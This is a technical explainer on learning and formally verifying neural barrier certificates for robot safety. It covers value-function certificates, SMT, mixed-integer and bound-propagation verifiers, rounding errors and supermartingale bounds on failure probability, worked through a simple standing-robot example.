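*How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (Serlin et al., 2023) explains what can go wrong with other choices. If the set includes irrecoverable states, no valid function exists, and the trained network violates condition 3 somewhere. If the set is too small, the certificate may be valid but cover too little of the state space. Without the term, the loss can reach zero even when the safe region is empty. The ideal set would contain every state from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely. Methods that compute this set on a grid become impractical beyond about five state variables.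 Where they do work, they produce a control barrier function directly, so the neural network is unnecessary.

### Value functions as barriers

Reinforcement learning can also find the set. Many of its algorithms already learn a value function V(x), which estimates the total discounted reward the robot will collect from state x. Tan and colleagues choose the reward so that this estimate separates safe states from irrecoverable ones. A step into the unsafe set earns 0 and ends the run, and every other step earns 1.

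Let V* be the value when the robot always takes the best action. From an indefinitely safe state it can earn 1 for ever:

V* = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

From a state that leads to failure within k steps whatever the robot does, it can earn at most

1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, every indefinitely safe state has a value of 100. If every irrecoverable state leads to failure within 10 steps, its value is at most 9.56. (The exact maximum is 8.65, because the step into failure earns no reward, but the looser bound is sufficient.) Unsafe states have a value of 0.

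No state has a value between 9.56 and 100, so for any threshold R in that gap, h = V* − R is negative at all unsafe and irrecoverable states and positive at all indefinitely safe ones. From each indefinitely safe state, some action leads to another, where h is the same, so h is a CBF, and finding it didn't require anyone to specify in advance which states are recoverable.

The gap depends on H, the assumed maximum number of steps to failure. If H is 40, as in the free-fall estimate for Hopper, irrecoverable states can score up to 33. Tan and colleagues used R = 50 in their experiments, which is high enough if H is at most 68 steps, or about half a second for Hopper.

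The standing robot has no such limit. If it starts a distance d beyond the point of no return at 0.1, its best option is to press on the tip of its foot, and it still falls after ln(0.1/d)/3 seconds. This time grows without bound as d shrinks. If the robot acts every 0.02 seconds and R is 50, even the exact value function classifies states up to 1.6 millimetres beyond the point of no return as safe. A higher R makes this strip thinner, but no R below 100 removes it. The same can happen with any robot that takes ever longer to fall the closer it starts to the boundary.

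### How accurate the value function must be

Training produces only an approximation V. Suppose it is within ε of V* at every state. With H = 10, irrecoverable states then score below 9.56 + ε and safe ones above 100 − ε. A threshold fits between them only if

ε < γᴴ/(2(1 − γ)) = 90.4/2 = 45.2

Tan and colleagues' worked example uses 1 − γᴴ where their theorem has γᴴ. The stated answer, about 47, doesn't follow from the theorem or from the example's formula, which gives 4.8.

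They describe the permitted error as very generous, but an error close to 45 is acceptable only if α is close to 1. The theorem also requires

α ≥ 2ε/(1/(1 − γ) + ε − R)

With the experimental values R = 50 and α = 0.1, V must stay within about 2.6 of V* at every state, on a scale from 0 to 100. One way to guarantee this is to bound the one-step error that training reduces, which is the difference between V(x) and the best available value of reward plus γV(next state). If this error is at most e at every state, V is within e/(1 − γ), or 100e, of V*, so the one-step error would have to stay below 0.026 everywhere. On CartPole, a plain network had an average one-step error of 2.4.

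### CartPole and the simulated walkers

Tan and colleagues measured validity and coverage at sampled states rather than trying to establish the theorem's accuracy condition. On CartPole, these measures revealed a problem that the reward did not. The plain network's policy balanced the pole for an average of 493 out of 500 steps, but its value function met the CBF conditions at only 48% of sampled states.

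Training runs end at the first violation, so the network gets almost no data from inside the unsafe set. Tan and colleagues added a loss term that trains the network to output 0 there. Used alone, the loss term raised validity to 60% but lowered coverage from 77% to 60%. Limiting the network's output had led to the same trade-off. Using the loss term and the output limit together brought validity close to 100%. Starting the training runs from more varied states increased coverage.

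They then used each learned function as a filter on a policy that chose actions at random. The networks estimate a value Q(x, u) for each action u, and whenever a random action's value was below R, the filter replaced that action with the one of highest value. Even the best network did not keep all 100 episodes safe. Tan and colleagues attribute this to validity being measured on samples, which provides only statistical evidence. A single episode can pass through hundreds of states, and one violation may be enough to end it.

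For Walker2d, Hopper and Ant, Tan and colleagues trained on existing recordings and relabelled each step with the reward of 1 or 0. These robots have too many possible actions to compare, so a second network supplied the replacement action. Random actions alone usually made the robots fall within 30 steps, but episodes lasted longer with the filter. Recordings of random behaviour gave the best filter on two of the three robots. The researchers argue that the filter has to recognise danger in the states that random actions lead to, which are rare in expert recordings.

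The experiment shows that a learned value function can delay a fall. It does not show that any state of these robots is safe indefinitely. The filter corrected only random actions, so the experiment did not test it with a policy trained to walk. Tan and colleagues left formal verification on these robots to future work. They point out that provable guarantees are impossible as long as the method treats the dynamics as a black box.

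### Certificates from one policy's runs

So and colleagues use a value function that needs neither a threshold nor a limit on the time to failure. Let ℓ(x) be a safety margin that is negative exactly on the unsafe set, and define h(x) as the smallest margin that the robot will ever have if it starts at x and follows a given policy. (So and colleagues write it with the opposite sign.)

This h satisfies the conditions almost by definition. The run starts at x, so h can't be larger than ℓ(x) and is therefore negative at every unsafe state. As the robot moves, less of the run remains, and the smallest margin in the remainder can only stay the same or rise. So dh/dt is never negative, and condition 3 holds for every α. This makes h a barrier certificate for that policy wherever h ≥ 0, and therefore also a CBF.

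For the standing robot, the margin could be ℓ = 0.2 − |ξ|. Under the policy with weights of 1.5, a robot that starts within ±0.1 never gets further out than where it started, while one that starts beyond 0.1 falls. The region h ≥ 0 is then ±0.1, the largest possible. Under the drifting policy, the region is the single point ξ = 0. To deal with bad policies, So and colleagues filter the policy with its own h, treat the result as a new policy and learn h again. In a simple example with one position and one velocity, two rounds were enough for the region to cover almost all the states from which safety is possible.

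In practice, runs have to end, so the network trains on the smaller of two numbers: the worst margin during a recorded run and its own estimate of h at the run's last state. A constant, very low output would also satisfy this rule, but the certificate would be empty. To avoid this, So and colleagues use a discount that they gradually reduce to zero during training.

They applied the method to a simulated F-16 fighter jet with 16 state variables, four more than Hopper has, and to two real quadcopters. However, the proof covers the exact function, not the network that approximates it. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, notes that the experiments left out the verification step that would close this gap. The survey credits Tan and colleagues with supplying that step, but the paper by Tan and colleagues describes the validity measure as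 a statistical argument, not a formal proof.

### Work since 2023

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to formally verify a value-function certificate for Hopper, Walker2d or Ant. The closest advance, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), does not verify a learned function. It starts from a small region around a resting state, where a simple linear controller provably keeps the robot safe, and then trains a backup policy to bring the robot back to this region from as far away as possible.

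At every control step, the program simulates the backup policy from the current state for a fixed time T. The state belongs to the certified region if the simulated run stays safe and ends in the small region. A separate layer adjusts the main policy's action so that the state stays in the certified region. The backup policy needs no certificate of its own, because a bad backup policy only makes the certified region smaller.

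For the standing robot, the small region could be ±0.02 and the backup policy could press on the end of the foot. Looking half a second ahead would then certify ±0.082, and looking a full second ahead would certify ±0.096. A longer lookahead T enlarges the region but adds constraints to the calculation at every control step.

Yun and colleagues report 100% safety on a unicycle model and on a quadrotor with 10 state variables. The guarantee requires known, deterministic equations of motion without sudden jumps. It also relies on control steps short enough, and checks along the simulated run close enough together, that the system cannot become unsafe in between.

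## How the certificate is checked for every state

A trained network h is only a candidate until a verifier has checked it at every state. For a fixed policy π in continuous time, the verifier has to prove that every state x in a given box satisfies

h(x) < 0  or  ∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) + αh(x) ≥ 0

where f gives the velocity of the state and ∇h is the gradient of h, so their product is dh/dt. The other two conditions are easier to check because they involve only h.

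The formula to be checked contains the certificate network, its gradient, the robot's dynamics and the policy network. In discrete time the formula has no gradient, but it contains the certificate at both the present state and the next. A control barrier function is easier to verify because its formula contains no policy network. Disturbances with known limits become extra inputs to the formula.

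Many verifiers accept only boxes, but the region h ≥ 0 has a curved edge. Li and colleagues explain that checking the inequality throughout the surrounding box is likely to fail even for a valid certificate. The formula therefore includes "h(x) < 0 or" to exempt the states where h is negative.

The box must also contain the whole region h ≥ 0. If the region touches the edge of the box, the robot could leave the box while h is still positive and reach unchecked states. The standing robot's region is ±0.08 metres, so a box of ±0.1 metres is large enough.

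### SMT solvers

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a formula with variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. To check a certificate, an engineer gives the solver the negation of the condition, which is that some state x has h(x) ≥ 0 and g(x) < 0, where g is again dh/dt + αh.

With α = 1, g equals 0.0064 − 1.6ξ² for the drifting robot, whose policy has weights of 0.9. The solver could return ξ = 0.07, where g is about −0.0014. For the policy with weights of 1.5, no such state exists, and the solver's proof of this also proves the condition.

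Researchers often use dReal, a solver from 2013 that can handle sines, exponentials and other nonlinear functions. It either proves that no state violates the condition, or returns a state that violates it or comes within δ of doing so, where δ is a tolerance the user sets. A proof from dReal is dependable, but a state it returns may actually satisfy the condition.

SMT solvers work with the exact formula, and the computation they need rises steeply with the size of the network. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Knoedler and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit at around 20 neurons in one or two hidden layers. This is a rule of thumb, and dReal verified two networks with 128 neurons each in about 11 and 30 minutes in tests by Vertovec and colleagues, though on systems with only two state variables.

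### Exact methods for ReLU networks

A ReLU neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, with output equal to its input. States that turn on the same neurons form a piece of the state space, and the network is linear on each piece. The hand proof for the standing robot relied on this, since it had to check the inequality only once for each of the policy's three pieces.

A computer can do the same for a larger network by moving from each piece to its neighbours and skipping pieces where h is negative. A network of 60 neurons has 2⁶⁰ possible activation patterns, about a billion billion, but most occur nowhere in the state space.

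A mixed-integer program leaves the choice of pattern to an optimisation solver. Suppose a neuron has input y between l and u, with l < 0 < u, and output z. A switch b, which can only be 0 or 1, then describes it exactly:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ y,  z ≤ ub,  z ≤ y − l(1 − b)

With b = 1 these constraints force z = y, and with b = 0 they force z = 0. The solver searches for the state and switch settings that minimize the left-hand side of the barrier condition. If the minimum is not negative, the condition holds everywhere. The solver can discard many settings at once if it shows that none of them can make the left-hand side negative.

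The rest of the formula must also be linear, or an engineer has to replace its curved parts with linear approximations and bound the error. In the worst case, the checking time still grows exponentially with the number of neurons, since the problem is NP-complete.

### A docking spacecraft

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses an exact verifier on a policy first trained with reinforcement learning. The policy steers a 12-kilogram spacecraft to a dock beside another spacecraft. The state has two position and two velocity variables. The speed limit is 0.2 metres per second at the dock and rises by about 0.002 metres per second for every metre of distance from it.

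For each of several network sizes, Mandal and colleagues trained a policy and simulated 4,000 runs. All but the smallest network docked in at least 99% of runs, but the share of safe runs varied erratically with size. It was 5% with two layers of 32 neurons, 100% with two layers of 64 and 92% with two layers of 200. For the proof, they chose a policy with two layers of 20 neurons and a certificate V with two layers of 30.

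V must be at most 1 at every start state and at least 1.00001 at every unsafe state. From any state with V ≤ 1 outside the dock, V must fall by at least 10⁻⁷ per step. With h = 1 − V, these requirements imply the discrete-time barrier conditions for the journey to the dock. They also guarantee that the spacecraft reaches the dock, because V has a lower limit and cannot keep falling forever.

Marabou, the verifier in this study, can give exact answers to such questions because the policy and certificate are ReLU networks and, in the standard model of relative orbital motion, the next state is a linear function of the present state and the thrust. Each query includes the certificate twice, so it contains 160 ReLU neurons in total. The speed limit is curved, so Mandal and colleagues replaced it with a linear over-approximation.

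Each attempt at the loop of training and checking had a limit of 12 hours. With an ordinary certificate, one attempt in 25 succeeded. Fixing the value of V by hand inside the dock and throughout the unsafe set made the condition on unsafe states true by construction. With this change, all five attempts succeeded for starts up to 2 metres from the dock in each direction, two out of five succeeded for 3 metres, and none succeeded for 4 metres.

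Chaining several policies covers more distant starts, because each policy brings the spacecraft into the region that the next one's certificate covers. A chain of five covers starts up to 11 metres away in each direction and took at least 5.7 hours to train and verify. Its guarantee applies to a controller that switches between the five policies. The loop also retrained the policies along with their certificates, so the proof covers the retrained policies and not the policy that reinforcement learning first produced.

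### Interval bounds on the standing robot

Bound propagation calculates a lower bound on g over a whole cell of states, without solving the formula exactly or going through the pieces. If the bound is zero or more, the condition holds throughout the cell. If it is negative, the condition may still hold, because the bound may be below the true minimum of g. The verifier then splits the cell and tries again on the parts.

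The simplest way to get such a bound is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. For the standing robot,

g = −6ξ(ξ − π(ξ)) + α(0.0064 − ξ²)

Take the cell where ξ lies between 0.06 and 0.08:

- The first neuron, ReLU(1.5ξ + 0.1), outputs between 0.19 and 0.22.
- The second neuron, ReLU(1.5ξ − 0.1), has an input between −0.01 and 0.02 and so outputs between 0 and 0.02.
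- The policy outputs −0.1 plus the first neuron minus the second, which is at least −0.1 + 0.19 − 0.02 = 0.07 and at most −0.1 + 0.22 − 0 = 0.12.
- The difference ξ − π(ξ) is therefore at least 0.06 − 0.12 = −0.06 and at most 0.08 − 0.07 = 0.01.

The capture point moves back towards the middle if this difference is negative. An interval from −0.06 to 0.01 includes both negative and positive values, so it does not show whether the capture point moves back. The term αh does not help, because h is zero at the end of the cell.

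The real difference never rises above −0.02 in this cell. The interval is wider because the calculation combined the first neuron's lowest output (at ξ = 0.06) with the second neuron's highest output (at ξ = 0.08), and no single state produces both.

Splitting the cell at 0.07 reduces this error. The same steps now give a difference between −0.045 and −0.015 in the lower half, and between −0.045 and −0.005 in the upper half. Both intervals are negative, so dh/dt is positive throughout the cell and both halves pass.

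Splitting is not enough near the middle of the foot. On the cell from 0 to 0.01, the policy outputs between 0 and 0.015, and the difference lies between −0.015 and 0.01. The lower bound on dh/dt is then −6 × 0.01 × 0.01 = −0.0006. On a cell from 0 to w, the bound is −6w², which gets closer to zero with every split but never reaches it. A verifier using this method to prove dh/dt ≥ 0 would keep splitting forever, even though the statement is true.

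The term αh makes the proof work. In the cell from 0 to 0.01, h is at least 0.0063. With α = 1, g is at least 0.0063 − 0.0006 = 0.0057, so the cell passes without a split. The hand proof showed that this certificate is valid for every α, but a verifier with loose bounds can prove this only if α is large enough to make up for them.

A complete run on the positive half of the region, with α = 1, takes nine cells:

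| Cell | Bounds on ξ − π(ξ) | Lower bound on dh/dt | Lower bound on h | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.08 | −0.12 to 0.10 | −0.0480 | 0 | split |
| 0 to 0.04 | −0.06 to 0.04 | −0.0096 | 0.0048 | split |
| 0.04 to 0.08 | −0.08 to 0.04 | −0.0192 | 0 | split |
| 0 to 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.02 | −0.0024 | 0.0060 | proven |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | −0.04 to 0.01 | −0.0024 | 0.0048 | proven |
| 0.04 to 0.06 | −0.05 to 0 | 0 | 0.0028 | proven |
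| 0.06 to 0.08 | −0.06 to 0.01 | −0.0048 | 0 | split |
| 0.06 to 0.07 | −0.045 to −0.015 | 0.0054 | 0.0015 | proven |
| 0.07 to 0.08 | −0.045 to −0.005 | 0.0021 | 0 | proven |

The negative half is a mirror image of the positive half. The cells are smallest at the edge of the region, where h is zero and so cannot offset a loose bound on dh/dt.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps the state in the calculation as a variable and bounds each neuron with straight lines instead of single numbers. In the cell from 0.06 to 0.08, the first neuron is always on and needs no approximation. The second has an input y between −0.01 and 0.02, and its output never rises above the straight line from 0 at y = −0.01 to 0.02 at y = 0.02:

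ReLU(y) ≤ ⅔(y + 0.01)

Since y = 1.5ξ − 0.1, the right-hand side equals ξ − 0.06. The policy's output is 1.5ξ minus that of the second neuron, so

π(ξ) ≥ 1.5ξ − (ξ − 0.06) = 0.5ξ + 0.06

and ξ − π(ξ) ≤ 0.5ξ − 0.06, which is at most −0.02 in this cell. The cell that interval arithmetic had to split passes at the first attempt, and the bound is exact.

The barrier condition also multiplies quantities together. In the example, dh/dt is 6 times the product of ξ and q = π(ξ) − ξ. A product of two variables is not linear, but there is a simple linear bound for it. If x is at least a and y is at least b, then (x − a)(y − b) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

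xy ≥ bx + ay − ab

This is one of the four inequalities of the McCormick relaxation. Another lower bound uses the upper limits of x and y, and the other two inequalities bound the product from above. In this cell ξ is at least 0.06 and q is at least 0.02, so ξq ≥ 0.02ξ + 0.06q − 0.0012. Substituting q ≥ 0.06 − 0.5ξ gives ξq ≥ 0.0024 − 0.01ξ. The right-hand side is smallest at ξ = 0.08, where it equals 0.0016. So dh/dt is at least 0.0096, which is its true minimum in the cell. Multiplying the lowest ξ by the lowest q would have given a lower bound on dh/dt of only 0.0072.

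In a deep network, the verifier usually starts at the output and replaces one layer at a time with linear bounds, until the bounds depend only on the state variables. Li and colleagues compare the running time to that of an ordinary gradient calculation. The linear bounds are exact here, but they aren't always, and larger networks still need splitting.

### Bounding the gradient of the certificate

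In the standing example, the gradient of h is −2ξ. The gradient of a neural certificate is a product of matrices, one per layer, and each matrix contains the slopes of that layer's activation function.

Several earlier verifiers for neural CBFs that combined bounds with splitting handled only ReLU networks. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is one example. The slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, so it is easy to compute. But if a neuron switches on inside a cell, its slope can only be bounded by 0 and 1, however small the cell is. With a smooth function such as tanh, the range of slopes shrinks as the cell gets smaller.

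Wang and colleagues had already verified tanh networks, but they bounded each component of the gradient only by a lowest and a highest number per cell. Vertovec and colleagues bound it with linear functions of the state, for tanh, ReLU and other activation functions. Their verifier works through five steps for each cell:

1. It bounds h with linear functions of the state.
2. It bounds the slope of every activation function with straight lines, then multiplies the layers' matrices together from last to first, with a McCormick relaxation at each product. The result is a linear lower and upper bound on every component of the gradient.
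3. It replaces the robot's dynamics with a linear approximation around the centre of the cell, plus a guaranteed bound on the error.
4. It combines the gradient with the dynamics by another McCormick relaxation and takes the best allowed action at the corners of the action set.
5. It adds the bound on αh and obtains one linear function that never lies above the left-hand side of the CBF condition.

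The cells are simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. A linear lower bound on a simplex is smallest at a corner, so the verifier only has to check n + 1 points in n dimensions. If the bound is at least zero at all of them, the cell passes. If upper bounds show that some state has h ≥ 0 and violates the inequality, that state is a counterexample. Otherwise the verifier cuts the simplex across its longest edge. Vertovec and colleagues chose simplices over boxes because the CBF condition couples several state variables, which makes splitting boxes less effective.

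### Six test systems

Vertovec and colleagues tested the method on a desktop computer with a 6-gigabyte graphics card. When they ran dReal for comparison, they gave it the same trained networks.

| System | State variables | Neurons per hidden layer of h | Cells | Time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 (exponential and sine terms, one obstacle) | 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
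| Barrier 3 (cubic term, two obstacles) | 2 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| Barrier 4 (aircraft avoiding an obstacle) | 3 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | timed out |
| Darboux (polynomial) | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 2D-Control (two control inputs, one obstacle) | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | no result given |
| Cart-Pole | 4 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | no result given |

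The new method was more than 300 times faster than dReal on the two systems where dReal finished. Part of the speedup comes from the graphics card, which processes many cells at once. Vertovec and colleagues did not compare their method with verifiers for ReLU networks, because their networks use tanh.

Cart-Pole is the largest system in the table, with four state variables. It needed over a hundred times as many cells as Barrier 4, which has three variables and a certificate network with the same hidden layers. The dynamics also differ, so the extra variable does not account for the whole increase, but the comparison gives some idea of how many cells a robot with twelve or more state variables might need.

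None of the six systems contains a policy network. The first four have no control input, so their barrier certificates apply to fixed equations of motion. The certificates for the last two are control barrier functions (CBFs), which prove that a safe action exists. The method could bound a policy network in the same way it bounds the certificate, but these tests do not show how much longer verification would then take.

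The Cart-Pole safety rule requires only that the cart stay within 2 metres of the middle of its track. It does not require the pole to stay upright, and the pole may lean by up to 30 degrees, the edge of the box. The formula also has no check at the box's limits on pole angle and velocity. If h is positive there, the proof does not rule out a run that leaves the box by crossing one of those limits.

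All six certificates have a certified share of 100%, which means the formula holds at every state in the box. The certified share doesn't measure coverage, because the empty certificate h = −1 would also score 100%.

### The tools in 2026

Vertovec and colleagues built their verifier for CBFs. α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues cover in their tutorial, also uses linear bounds and splitting, but it is a general tool. It can check barrier certificates, stability and other properties that reduce to inequalities over a box. According to Wang and colleagues, the bounding method it builds on had won the field's yearly verification competition several times by 2024.

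The user writes the policy, the dynamics and the certificate as one program in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and states the inequality to prove. If the inequality contains a gradient, the tool adds the steps of the chain rule to the program and bounds them like any other steps. The program may use only operations for which the tool has linear bounds. These include sines, divisions, maxima and the common activation functions, but not a contact solver like MuJoCo's.

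A typical check starts by searching for a state that violates the condition. The tool picks a large batch of states and moves each one in the direction that most reduces the left-hand side of the condition. If any state violates the condition, the check ends. Otherwise the tool computes one bound for the whole box and splits the box into smaller cells only if that bound is inconclusive. It can process tens of thousands of cells at once on a graphics card, and it keeps searching for violations inside them.

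The choice of which variable to split matters more as the number of variables grows. The obvious rule is to halve the longest side of the box. Li and colleagues often instead multiply the length of each side by the slope of the lower bound in that direction and halve the side with the largest result. This avoids unnecessary splits along a variable that has a wide range but hardly affects the condition.

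The tool returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when it reaches the time limit before finding a proof or a counterexample.

### What "unknown" means

A verifier is sound if it reports "verified" only when the condition holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a genuine counterexample. A safety guarantee depends on soundness. An incomplete verifier is still useful, but it may fail to verify a valid certificate.

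Marabou is sound and complete for piecewise-linear problems like the docking spacecraft, while Wang and colleagues' method is sound but not complete. They verified CBFs for an inverted pendulum and a simple navigation task by bounding h, its gradient and the velocity of the state separately, as if each could come from a different state in the cell. Their verifier also stops splitting cells at a minimum size. They point out that a failed check therefore does not show that the function is invalid.

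The standing robot's largest certificate, h = 0.01 − ξ², shows how a correct certificate can defeat a verifier. At the edge of its region, ξ = ±0.1, both h and dh/dt are zero. For ξ between 0.067 and 0.1, the policy outputs 0.1 and

g = (0.1 − ξ)(6ξ + α(0.1 + ξ))

Neither factor is negative, so g ≥ 0, and a method that examines each linear piece exactly can confirm this. Interval arithmetic can't, because on a cell of width w that ends at 0.1, its lower bound on dh/dt is −0.9w, and h adds nothing to that bound. The last cell therefore fails however often the verifier splits it. For any tolerance δ, dReal would report a possible counterexample at the edge, since g is within δ of a violation there. α,β-CROWN accepts only strict inequalities, and g > 0 is false at ξ = 0.1.

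An "unknown" may therefore mean that the certificate is wrong, that the bounds are too loose, that the condition holds with no margin, or that the verifier ran out of time. More time helps with only some of these. Reducing the region to ±0.08 solves the problem for the standing robot, because g is then at least 0.0064 everywhere with α = 1. An engineer can retrain a neural certificate with larger tolerances in the loss. In Wang and colleagues' version of the learner-verifier loop, unresolved cells supply new training samples even when the verifier has found no violation in them.

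A robot that starts in a proven cell can move into an unresolved one, and from there it might leave the region. Until the verifier has proven every cell that contains states with h ≥ 0, there is no guarantee for any start whose run might reach an unresolved cell. A check that resolved 99.9% of the cells is therefore not a proof of 99.9% safety.

### Rounding errors

The proofs so far assume exact real numbers, but computers round. With the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart. The robot's computer rounds the policy's output, so the real action differs slightly from the one in the formula. The verifier also rounds while it calculates bounds, so a lower bound it computes as zero might really be slightly negative.

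Neither error matters for the standing robot, because the smallest margin among the five proven cells is 0.0021, tens of thousands of times larger than the rounding errors in such a small calculation. Errors can accumulate in a network with hundreds of neurons, which adds up many more terms.

The spacecraft certificate has a much smaller margin. Mandal and colleagues required V to fall by at least 10⁻⁷ per step. They trained for a drop of 10⁻⁴ at the sampled states, so the real drop may be far larger at most states, but their check proves only 10⁻⁷. They ran Marabou with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. By default, Gurobi accepts solutions that violate a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶, which is ten times the drop they had to prove. With default settings, a result that depends on such small differences is not fully reliable, although this does not show that their certificates are wrong.

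A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the computed interval still contains the exact value. An engineer can bound the error that rounding in the policy causes in the action and treat it as a disturbance. Both measures widen the bounds slightly, so the proof succeeds only if the certificate satisfies its conditions with some margin.

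## Certificates that bound the probability of failure

The proofs so far require bounded disturbances. Suppose instead that random pushes shift the standing robot's capture point once per control step of 0.02 seconds, and that the shifts follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3 millimetres. A Gaussian has no upper limit, so a single push could move the capture point from the middle of the feet to 0.2 metres away, where the robot counts as fallen. A shift of that size, 67 standard deviations, will never be seen in practice, but its probability isn't zero. Therefore no bounded region is forward invariant, and no barrier certificate exists.

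If the probability of failure at every step is at least some fixed q > 0, the chance of surviving N steps is at most (1 − q)ᴺ, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that with Gaussian disturbances and a bounded safe set, a run eventually leaves the set with probability 1. It is still possible to prove a useful upper bound on the probability of failure within a given time.

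Cutting off the ends of the bell curve would again limit the size of the pushes, but a barrier certificate must then allow for the largest push in the same direction at every step. The two-neuron policy with weights of 1.5 brings the capture point back by at most 2.06 millimetres per step, so steady pushes of 3 millimetres would drive the robot out of any region. Random pushes of that size mostly cancel out, and a bound on the probability of failure can account for this.

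### Supermartingale certificates

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. A supermartingale certificate is a function V of the state that behaves this way along the closed loop, or nearly so. It satisfies four conditions:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
2. V(x) ≤ η at every start state.
3. V(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
4. E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x) + c at every state with V(x) < 1.

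Here η and c are small non-negative numbers, and E is the average over the disturbances. A low V means safety and a high V means danger, the reverse of h.

To derive the bound, freeze each run at the first state where V is 1 or more. A frozen run's V no longer changes, and the expected V of the others rises by at most c per step. The average of V over all runs is therefore at most η + cN after N steps. Every run that has failed by then is frozen at a value of at least 1, and no run has a negative value to offset it, so the average is at least as large as the probability of failure. This gives

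P(failure within N steps) ≤ η + cN

With η = 0.01, c = 0.00001 and N = 1,000 steps, the bound on the probability of failure is η + cN = 0.01 + 0.01, or 2%. Over 10,000 steps, the bound for the same certificate rises to 11%. At 99,000 steps, about 13 minutes for Hopper, it reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

If c = 0, the bound is η for every N, and so for all time. This is Ville's inequality. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) states it on a different scale: a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. An all-time bound cannot help the standing robot under Gaussian pushes, because that robot is certain to fall eventually, so η would have to be at least 1. A finite-time bound becomes possible if the expected value is allowed to grow in a controlled way, an idea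 that Cao and colleagues credit to Steinhardt and Tedrake (2012).

The 2% reflects only the randomness in the disturbances. It is not a level of statistical confidence, because the conditions hold for certain from every start state. A bound from sampled runs, without a certificate, carries the further risk that the sample was misleading.

### The standing robot under random pushes

For the standing robot, take

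V = (ξ/0.08)¹⁰

V reaches 1 at ±0.08 metres, so the bound covers every run that leaves this region, and a robot can't fall without leaving it. At the edge of the start set, where ξ = 0.05, V is 0.0091, so η = 0.01 is enough.

In the middle section, the policy alone would take the robot from ξ to 0.969ξ in one step. A Gaussian push then adds a random amount, and the expected tenth power of the sum is an exact polynomial in ξ. Just inside the edge of the region, V falls by about 0.09 on average, because the policy's correction outweighs the pushes. Nearer the middle, V is almost zero and the pushes raise it slightly. The largest expected rise, about 0.0000084, occurs 3.2 centimetres from the middle. So c = 0.00001 is also enough, and the robot stays in the region for 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, with probability at least 98%.

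By a rough calculation, the true probability of failure is below one in ten thousand. The bound is loose because it depends on the choice of V as well as on the robot. If V were a square instead of a tenth power, η alone would be 0.39.

### Bounding an average over a region

When V is a neural network, there is usually no formula for its expected next value. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) bounds this value in two stages, first for one state and then for a whole cell of states.

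For a given state, the verifier splits the range of possible disturbances into parts. For each part, it uses interval arithmetic to compute an upper bound on V over the possible next states, then multiplies that bound by the part's probability. The sum of these products is at least the expected value of V at the next state.

Suppose the pushes are spread evenly between −3 and 3 millimetres, and the standing robot is at 41.3 millimetres, where V is 0.00134. Without a push, it would move to 40 millimetres. If the verifier splits the pushes into two halves, the worst next positions are 40 millimetres for one half and 43 for the other. The average of V at these positions is 0.00150, which is higher than the current value, so the verifier can't show that V falls on average. With six equal parts, the bound drops to 0.00120, which is low enough to show it. The exact average is 0.00106.

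To extend the result from the centre of a cell to the whole cell, the verifier again uses a Lipschitz constant K, this time for the expected next value. If every point in the cell is within a distance τ of its centre, the bound at the centre must be at least τK below the lowest V in the cell. For a network, K comes from multiplying limits on how steep the certificate, the dynamics and the policy are.

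A single K has to cover the whole state space, including the places where V is steepest. For the standing robot, V rises at 125 per metre near ±0.08 but only at about 0.3 per metre around 41 millimetres. With the larger figure, the state that just passed the check covers a cell extending only about a thousandth of a millimetre either way. The cell is this small because of the certificate's shape, not because of the policy.

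### What the logarithm changes

Badings and colleagues use a certificate that is at most 1 on the start states and at least 1/(1 − ρ) on the unsafe set, where ρ is the probability of success to be proven. Multiplying it by 1 − ρ gives the scale used above, with η = 1 − ρ. Proving a 99.9999% probability of success requires a certificate that rises from at most 1 on the start states to at least a million on the unsafe set, so it must be steep somewhere in between.

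They therefore train a network U to represent the logarithm of the certificate. U only has to climb from 0 to ln(1,000,000), which is about 13.8. The condition on the expected next value becomes

log E[exp(U(next state))] ≤ U(x) − ε

for some ε > 0. If U satisfies it, exp(U) is an ordinary certificate, so the guarantee is the same.

The gain arises because subtracting the cell's margin τK from U in logarithmic form divides the permitted expected value by a factor, whereas the ordinary check subtracts a fixed amount from it. In a worked example with ρ = 99.99%, the certificate's value in a cell is about 148. The logarithmic check permits an expected next value of up to 145. The ordinary check, which uses the steepness of the whole certificate, permits at most −52, and no non-negative function can satisfy that. The ordinary check would need a grid more than 60 times finer in every dimension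 to permit 145.

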